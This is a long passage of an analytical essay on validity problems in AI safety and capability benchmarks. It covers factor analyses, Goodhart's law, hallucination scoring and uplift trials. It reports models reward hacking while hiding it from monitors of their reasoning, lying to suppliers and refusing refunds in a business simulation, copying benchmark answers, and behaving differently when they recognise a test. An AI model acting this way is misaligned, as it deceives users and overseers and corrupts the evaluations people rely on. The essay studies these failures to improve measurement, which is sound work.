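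The separate scores have more problems than the drop from 13 flags to one suggests. Under a looser cutoff, about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. The single score had 94 flags, and the separate scores had 50 in total. Some of these may arise because models from the same developer share training methods and so aren't independent. The separate scores can also hide real differences between developers, because they are calculated from the same items the researchers were testing.

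The 81 models were those on the leaderboard with complete data, so a different set of models might give a different structure. Two language models graded every reply on a five-point scale. Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks, so a nearly perfect reply counted the same as full compliance. They didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original grader.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

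*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis published by the UK institute AISI, compares results across benchmarks instead of within one. The researchers collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated a separate level for each model on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, looking for a smaller number of dimensions that could explain the correlations between benchmarks.

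One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The table shows the three factors and the kind of grader each benchmark uses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity score, classifier |
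| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

Levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so the two benchmarks reward much the same behaviour. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. Strictness has almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01).

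The factors' names may not accurately describe what they measure. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither falls under the factor named "refusal strictness". The factors also match the kinds of grader exactly, so differences in grading could explain some of the separation between factors. Desai and colleagues similarly found that, across a set of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. Regrading all eight benchmarks with one good grader would help show how much of the separation comes from grading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries and say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

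Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in the AISI analysis, and Stewart and colleagues, in the HELM audit, agree that one number can't represent safety. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give each model a single HarmBench level, while Stewart and colleagues find that one level isn't enough. HarmBench's copyright items may explain much of the difference. The AISI analysis used 296 HarmBench items, which suggests that it left out the copyright ones, and Stewart and colleagues also found something close to a single scale without them.

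Even a test that measures only one property may measure the wrong one, since assistant B would score high on refusal strictness. Filters can also distort the result, as in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), where they alone gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores.

### Shorter tests and manipulated ones

Once researchers know each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can drop the items that carry little information. An adaptive test chooses each new item to suit the system's estimated level so far. In the AISI analysis, about ten adaptive items estimated a model's full score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, and reduced the cost of the test by 97% to 99%. The advantage shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Shortening a test in this way also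 does not make it more valid.

The fitted model can also reveal patterns of answers that a system's overall level doesn't explain, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible on only some HarmBench items, as a system might if it recognised a test. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, a check for such patterns caught at least 90% of these runs. It caught only 35% when the models were cautious on every item, because their answers then looked like those of an ordinary strict model. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier level raised detection to between 94% and 97%. However, these models were following instructions, and one trained to evade the check could be harder to catch.

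### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Safetywashing*. They combined results from 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations. A developer could improve either score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety.

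Jailbreak tests on HarmBench were an exception, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.08, so these results rule out a strong positive link but establish little else. General caution is therefore a more likely rival explanation for refusal counts than general capability.

Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark probably measures capability. The correlation could have other causes, since the companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Comparing two versions of one model, with and without the safety training, would be a better test of whether the training worked. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation isn't evidence of quality, since a benchmark that scored models at random would also have one.

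Later studies have had mixed results. Using 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that a single level fits results on ethics and capability benchmarks about as well as it fits results on two capability benchmarks. The pairing of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks needed separate levels most. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ item, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

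The link between safety and capability looks weaker for agents. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies. It used that rating as a measure of capability, although Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as a measure of alignment.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared agent-safety benchmarks with a composite of two knowledge tests. The composite correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but −0.16 after they added more models. Correlations from small samples can be badly misleading. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation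 was 0.02 across 18 models.

Low capability can raise a safety score too. AgentHarm counts an agent's failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Its safety score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

### A total as an index

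The best reply is that a total can be useful without measuring any single property. A cost-of-living index combines the prices of bread and rent, even though they needn't rise together, and it is useful because households want to know what the whole basket of goods costs. A safety total could similarly represent the amount of harm that a system's answers would allow.

Measurement theorists call the two cases reflective and formative. In a reflective model, an underlying property causes the observations, as temperature causes the readings on several thermometers. Each observation is xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ, where η is the property, λᵢ is how strongly it affects that observation, and εᵢ is error. In a formative model, the observations make up the total, as income and education make up socioeconomic status. The simplest version is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. *Indexing vs. Measuring* proposes keeping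 "measuring" for the reflective case and calling the formative one "indexing".

*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators* quotes a test by Bollen and Diamantopoulos that helps to distinguish a measurement of one property from an index. The test is to imagine a change in one indicator and ask whether it would change the thing of interest. Suppose G's developer adds a filter that blocks song lyrics, and G's copyright passes rise from 20 to 90. G's tendency to refuse dangerous requests hasn't changed, so the higher total is misleading as a measurement of that tendency, but the increase is correct if the total is an index of how much harmful or unlawful material the product withholds.

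Youden's J is also an index, because it combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, and models that do more of one tend to do less of the other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard a much more coherent scale. The reversed average measures strictness well, but it gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, and few buyers want a model to be as strict as possible.

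Some theorists reject formative measurement. Edwards (2011), in *The fallacy of formative measurement*, argues that it rests on ideas about constructs and causes that are hard to defend. His objection applies most strongly to someone who treats a sum of results as a real attribute of the system, and less to someone who claims only to have built a useful summary. *Confirmatory Composite Analysis* describes such composites as designed objects and contrasts them with abilities or attitudes, which researchers assume exist in nature.

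The audit's result therefore refutes the reading of the HarmBench total as a measure of one property, but leaves open the reading of it as an index that combines different parts. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite may be enough for ranking overall safety. Anyone who defends the total as an index doesn't have to show that the parts correlate, but does have to justify which parts are in it and how much each one counts. Leaving an item out of a reflective test mainly makes it less precise, because the other items measure the same thing, whereas leaving rent out of a cost-of-living index changes what the index measures.

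HarmBench weights each kind of item by its count, so its 100 copyright items make up a quarter of the total. G and H tie only because of that weight. If the standard and contextual items kept their relative weights, G would lead with copyright below a quarter and H would lead with it above. G scores 87% and H 64% when copyright has no weight, but G scores 64% and H 72% when all three kinds have equal weight.

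A safety index could weight each kind of request by how often users make it and how much harm an answer would do, much as a cost-of-living index weights prices by what households buy. People will disagree about the harm, so the publisher should also report the score for each kind of request and let readers apply their own weights.

The stated weights may also differ from the weights that decide the ranking. Suppose an index gives two benchmarks equal weight, and models score 92% to 96% on the first and 40% to 90% on the second. The first benchmark is saturated and can change a model's average by at most 2 points, while the second can change it by 25, so the ranking will be almost the same as on the second benchmark alone.

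## Checking how the count behaves once it is a target

Once buyers rank models by an index like this, developers have a reason to raise it with the least work they can. The lyrics filter would give G 70 more passes, while teaching G to refuse the 19 standard requests it still mishandles would probably take more work and add at most 19.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, to a 1997 paper by Strathern. Campbell's law, which may be older than Goodhart's, is that relying on an indicator for decisions tends to distort the process it is supposed to monitor. If developers chase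 the completion rate on a test, the rate may stop tracking useful work (Goodhart's law), and the agents themselves may get worse (Campbell's law).

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, of which the regressional one needs no bad behaviour. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of an agent on 100 tasks each. The versions' true completion rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance adds an error of about 5 points to each score. On average, the top-scoring version will score about 73% but have a true rate of about 67%, because the developer has selected partly for luck. If the developer reruns it on new tasks, its score will probably drop by 6 or 7 points. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this is the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure and not what the law is about. Testers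 still need to allow for the drop, or they will mistake it for evidence of cheating.

In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores no longer holds at very high ones. Among assistants that refuse 50% to 80% of harmful requests, those with higher refusal rates may well be better at recognising harm. But the easiest way to reach 100% is to refuse nearly everything, so an assistant that reaches it may not be better at recognising harm.

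Training can raise a score by changing a sign of success without changing what the sign used to indicate. For example, careful agents might tend to finish a job by listing the files they changed, so the list predicts a completed task. Training an agent to write the list would then raise its score with a grader that looks for one, but the agent wouldn't complete any more tasks.

The adversarial mechanism requires someone whose goals differ from those of whoever set the target. In colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A contractor whose pay depends on passing tests could write a program that returns the values the tests check for and does nothing else.

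How much damage this does depends on how wrong the count can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure further is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the measure is off by a very large amount (the tail of the error distribution). Suppose one in 1,000 versions of an agent passes every test without doing any work. Because such a version gets the top score, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten versions has a 1% chance of choosing one. With 1,000 versions, the chance is 63%, so a more thorough search is more likely to end with a useless agent.

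### Choosing by the count, training on it, and recognising the test

A count can become a target in three situations, which need different checks. In the first, a developer uses the count only to choose between finished versions of a model. The chosen version's score is then too high on average, but retesting it on fresh items with the same grader corrects most of the error.

If training rewards the count, the tester needs not only fresh items but also a way of judging the output different from the one used in training. Reinforcement learning makes any rewarded behaviour more common, including behaviour that fools the grader, and a model that has learned to fool a grader will probably do so on new items too. It also helps to know which part of training encouraged the behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring how much each training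 pressure makes a trait more common.

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody has optimised the count. New items or a better grader will not help if the model can recognise the new test as easily as the old one. The tester has to vary the signs that reveal the test, or compare the test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

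Quiz scores are the simplest example of how a count can reward the wrong behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models state plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

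Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for each error. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so the guess with a 20% chance is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. (The paper prints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

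Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though under its scoring guide such an answer might score lower than a passable one containing a falsehood. They argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucination would not help much as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

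OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last two columns show those results with the proposed penalties applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
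| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, is ahead by 2 points if only correct answers count, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors. It stays ahead only if the penalty for each error is less than about 0.04 points. Both models score below zero at both thresholds, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score higher than either.

The argument about incentives is sound, since a reply that always scores zero can't beat one that might score a point. It is harder to tell how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues themselves trace many errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the two models in the table differ in much more than their willingness to guess. Training the same model under each scoring rule and comparing the results would be a more direct test.

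Critics have worried about overcorrecting. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. A threshold deals with this in principle, because a model that could answer correctly loses a point by abstaining, but it only works if models respond to the threshold.

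### Abstaining more without following the rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how often 12 versions of small open models abstained from answering questions. The prompts used a scale on which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t, and an error earns 0. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

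The models were mostly reacting to the wording, so the rise from 20% to 91% does not show that they had become careful about uncertainty. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but it lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Some models treated up to 40% of questions inconsistently, for example by abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

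The models may have responded poorly to the thresholds because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, so Moon also told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as the rule requires and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. A model that followed the thresholds but switched gradually could score as low as about 0.22, so the models' responses were very weak even by a lenient standard.

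Larger models do better, but they still perform poorly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' work published in *Nature* in April 2026, includes a case study of four leading models. According to Moon, these models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

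*I-CALM* (2026) tried a prompt that offers 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence, compared with 50% if "I don't know" earns nothing. Moon reports that the models in that study reacted far more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty for errors, and suggests that they may respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns. A test that states a scoring rule should therefore report how often the model abstains, whether that changes with the threshold, and which questions it still answers.

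Only some benchmark scoring has changed. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports that Artificial Analysis now measures hallucination rates in addition to scoring models on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have the same index score but hallucination rates of 15% and 54%, respectively. The pass-or-fail coding benchmarks still give a zero both to an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug and to one that submits a broken patch.

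### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or earning credit from a grader without doing the task as intended. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a small training run, not part of any product, in which it had accidentally exposed this reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts.

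Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words connected with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

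Suppose a sample of work contained 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased in line with those features, to 126 in a sample of the same size at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 hacks at the start and 80 at the end. Counting the hacks it mentioned would show a fall of 10%, and counting the relevant words would show a fall of 61%, even though the total number of hacks had risen by 26% and the number it didn't mention had risen from about 11 to 46.

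In a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from one small run, and the features of the solutions are only a sign of hacking. The comparison also suggests that counting admitted shortcuts can be useful while training puts no pressure on them. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's safety documents, Google says it avoids training models directly against its monitors for this reason.

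### Passing a completion test without doing the task

An agent can also game the result itself. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and is scored on its final bank balance. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third, behind two OpenAI models. *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, found that the model had fabricated confirmation letters, refused refunds for faulty goods, exploited invoice mistakes and lied to suppliers. In one published log, the model reasoned that it should ignore a customer's claim because a refund would lower its final score.

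Argon earned the simulated money, so the score supports a claim that it can make money in this simulation, but not that it could run a business that customers and suppliers would keep dealing with. The logs also aren't enough to tell how much the misconduct contributed to Argon's ranking. To find out, a tester could deduct from each balance the refunds and other sums the business owed and rank the models again, or report the balance only for runs without a violation, as in the earlier test of personal assistants.

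Scale AI's check of SWE-Bench Pro comes closer to measuring how gaming affects a score. The model that had copied 351 reference solutions solved only 237 of those tasks once the testers blocked GitHub. So roughly 114 of its passes, or 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, seem to have depended on copying, though results vary between runs. Subtracting every suspicious pass would overcorrect, because the model solved about two-thirds of the copied tasks without GitHub.

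Comparing patches with the reference solution finds exact copies but misses paraphrased ones. Blocking access to a shortcut measures what the agent can do without it, but testers can block only the shortcuts they have thought of. Mowshowitz's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* describes an internal OpenAI model that obtained the answers to a cybersecurity test from outside, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. For high-stakes tests, people therefore need to examine a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, preferably before anyone publishes the score.

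### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently from how it would with a real user. Let r be the share of test items that the model recognises, and let it refuse a share a of harmful requests when it recognises the test and a share b when it doesn't. The test then gives a refusal rate of

r × a + (1 − r) × b.

If the model recognises half the items as test items, refuses 99% of those and refuses 85% of the rest, its test score is 92%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary use, and the requests are similar, it will refuse 85% of harmful requests there and answer 15%, nearly twice the 8% it answered in the test.

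Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises evaluations much more often than earlier Gemini models did, but that there is evidence both for and against a real effect on its results. A tester can't settle the question just by comparing the items on which a model mentions being tested with the others, because items that look like tests may also be the most blatantly harmful, and the model might refuse those anyway. The model may also recognise some tests without mentioning it, just as many of the shortcuts in Google's training run went unmentioned. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, but they then have to validate that measurement too.

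A better test changes the apparent setting and keeps the request the same. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests in two versions, one of which states that the reply will be graded. The model refuses 14 requests only in the graded version and 2 only in the plain version. Its refusal rate is therefore 6 percentage points higher when told it will be graded, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points. Differences in how harmful the requests are can't explain this result, because both versions use the same requests.

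A model can also behave worse when it is told it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find. The model often cheated on tests. It still refused when ordinary users asked for help with something like a terrorist plot, and it did no worse than regular Claude Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. But Anthropic could get it to go along with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

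A standard refusal test that didn't mention grading would have missed this problem, and one that did would have made the model look more dangerous than it was in ordinary conversation. The model was an extreme case built for research, so it is weak evidence of how often released models behave this way. Still, testers shouldn't assume that recognizing a test always makes a model look safer.

### What the checks cost

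The most direct protection against training on the count is a second measure that is not used to train models or choose between them. For coding agents, this could be review by maintainers, as in METR's study, where four maintainers read 343 patches. Such review takes time, and the developer cannot use the verdicts to improve the model. If the developer starts picking versions by the second measure, it also becomes a target, and its results will be too high for the same reason as the first measure's.

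A small set of new items can miss a real drop in score. If an agent scored 73% on the old items and its true rate on new ones is 63%, the tester needs about 340 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The new items must also be as hard as the old ones. Running a few older models on both sets helps check this, provided those models had no chance to train on either. A drop for the new model alone is then more suspicious than a drop for all of them.

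Separate benchmarks can serve a similar purpose if they measure the same property in a different way. HalluHard tests for false statements in three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 30% of cases even with web search. Two Chinese reasoning models that do well on other benchmarks did especially badly, which raised the suspicion that their developers had optimised them for benchmark scores. But HalluHard may be testing a different ability, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that anyone gamed a test.

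Comparison with ordinary use is the best check on whether a model treats tests differently, but it is slow, raises privacy problems and is easy to do badly, and real requests come without correct answers. When Google launched Argon, anonymous employees told Bloomberg that the model struggled with some real programming work despite its impressive scores. Google called this inaccurate. Schoon (2026) covered the dispute in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*. Neither impressions from a few employees nor a company's confidence in its own model can settle the dispute. A fair comparison would use blind review, as METR's did, on a random sample of real jobs, and include an older model for reference.

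The last check is to record the count and an independent measure for every release and see whether they diverge. METR's study was a small version of this, but its five models were too few to tell whether test scores and acceptance by maintainers were diverging. The check mainly takes patience, because the tester has to keep paying for the second measure over many releases without changing how it works. Saturation can also make a measure flatten out, so the tester has to make sure that the independent measure can still rise.

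Optimising a proxy can still improve the property it stands for. In the example of 20 versions of an agent, choosing by the flawed score gave the developer an agent with a true completion rate of about 67%, compared with the average of 60%. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* finds that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, training on an imperfect reward can often help up to a critical point and does harm beyond it. In METR's study, acceptance by scikit-learn's maintainers rose faster than test scores. A developer can reasonably keep training on a count while an independent measure rises with it. If the count keeps rising after the independent measure stops, the developer should look at what the newest passes have in common before rewarding any more of them.

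## Linking the count to effects outside the test

Maintainers who review an agent's patches are stricter than a test program, but they still judge the patches rather than their effects. A company buys a coding agent because it wants more or better software, and a regulator asks for refusals because it wants fewer people harmed. Criterion validity, or how well a score predicts an outcome of interest, is hard to establish for these outcomes because they depend on people and organisations as well as the AI system.

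### Predicting an outcome and changing it

Suppose a researcher surveys 50 software companies and finds that those whose coding agents have higher benchmark scores release more software. An investor could use the scores to predict which companies will release the most. But a company considering a better agent needs to know how much its own releases would rise, and the survey is poor evidence of that. The companies with the best agents may also have the most money and the best engineers, and so might release more software with any agent.

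The average effect of using the agent is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a company's number of releases with the agent and Y(0) is its number without it. Nobody can observe both for the same company at the same time, so researchers need a comparison group. In a randomised trial, companies are assigned the agent at random, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

When researchers can't randomise, they often use a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how much each group changed. If companies that adopted an agent went from 10 releases a year to 13, while companies without one went from 6 to 7, the estimated effect is 3 − 1 = 2 releases a year, not the 6 that separate the groups afterwards. The estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent.

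Even if an agent has an effect outside the test, raising its score may not increase that effect. A new version might complete more benchmark tasks because it is better at small fixes that a company's developers already made quickly. To decide whether to pay for the upgrade, the company needs to know the new version's effect compared with the old one's.

### Twice as many pull requests at one company

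In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

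AI didn't necessarily cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the April 2026 level of use. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Productive developers may use AI more because they have more work to give it. Depending on the statistical method, the average increase after adoption ranges from about 14% to 42%, and the two lowest estimates are compatible with no effect. He and colleagues think the methods behind those two estimates understate an effect that grows with use.

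Developers had a target for pull requests, which they could have met by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they apparently didn't. But more lines of code aren't necessarily more valuable, and He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but total pull requests rose faster. Developers revert only the faults that somebody notices, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The stable revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that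 is hard to maintain.

### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured finished software as well as code. Drawing on a sample of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who started using an AI tool with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. According to MIT Sloan, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. On four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

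They attribute the smaller gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that extra AI work is a poor replacement for human work. A standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weights on AI work (A) and human work (H) is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI work (A) rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while human work (H) stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but with any weights there is a limit to what AI can add while human work stays fixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the load on each reviewer doubled.

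The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues measured output only as far as pull requests, not releases or customers' use. Their results for pull requests roughly agree. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a developer raised pull requests by 65% in Demirer and colleagues' data, which is between He and colleagues' estimate of 46% and the raw doubling. The same agents raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on which output researchers count.

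Detailed records from one company let He and colleagues examine code review and test for gaming. But the company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so they regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. Demirer and colleagues covered many more developers, but those developers also chose whether to use the tools.

Releases and downloads are also imperfect measures. If each release contains more improvements than before, the number of releases understates the gain. Total app usage is hard to raise because people have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from another. Flat usage is therefore weak evidence that the new software is useless, but it counts against the claim that 180% more coding brings 180% more benefit.

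Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI in a 2025 randomised trial by METR, as He and colleagues note. Randomisation makes this result strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The result fits a pattern in the newer study, where AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that chance could explain. A buyer with a large, old codebase should therefore run its own comparison before relying on either average.

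### Why a refusal is not a harm prevented

Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 requests for dangerous instructions. Of these, 980 come from people who are curious or testing the system and would never act on the answer. Of the other 20 people, 15 find the same information elsewhere and four lack the skill or equipment to use it. The 1,000 refusals therefore prevent one harmful act. If the assistant had answered that one person and refused the other 999 requests, its refusal rate would have been 99.9%, but it would have prevented no harmful acts.

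The harm that a refusal prevents depends on the difference

P(harm if the system answers) − P(harm if it refuses).

Researchers can estimate how much a model changes people's chance of success by giving some people access to it and comparing their results with those of people without access. A refusal rate doesn't measure the chance of success in either group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as the change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Anthropic argues that the right comparison is the most easily accessible alternative, usually the internet.

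### Trials with novices in biology

Two studies gave novices access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 and compared them with novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used written and computer-based tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to the two conditions for eight weeks of work in a real laboratory.

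| Outcome | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology tests | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Finished the core laboratory tasks, forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Finished the core laboratory tasks, actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models helped novices a great deal on the tests. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, though the models often did even better alone. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, which seems to be a ratio of odds, since 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The written tests had only ten participants, so the gain could be quite different in another group.

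In the laboratory, four of 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without them. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. That interval excludes the 15-point gain in the forecasts, but not a doubling of the success rate. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

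The models may still have helped with parts of the work. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. From all the tasks combined, they estimate that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The laboratory result surprised many experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters had some reason to expect a larger effect. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) article by one of the people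 who ran the trial. That score was evidence of the model's knowledge, but a novice also had to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

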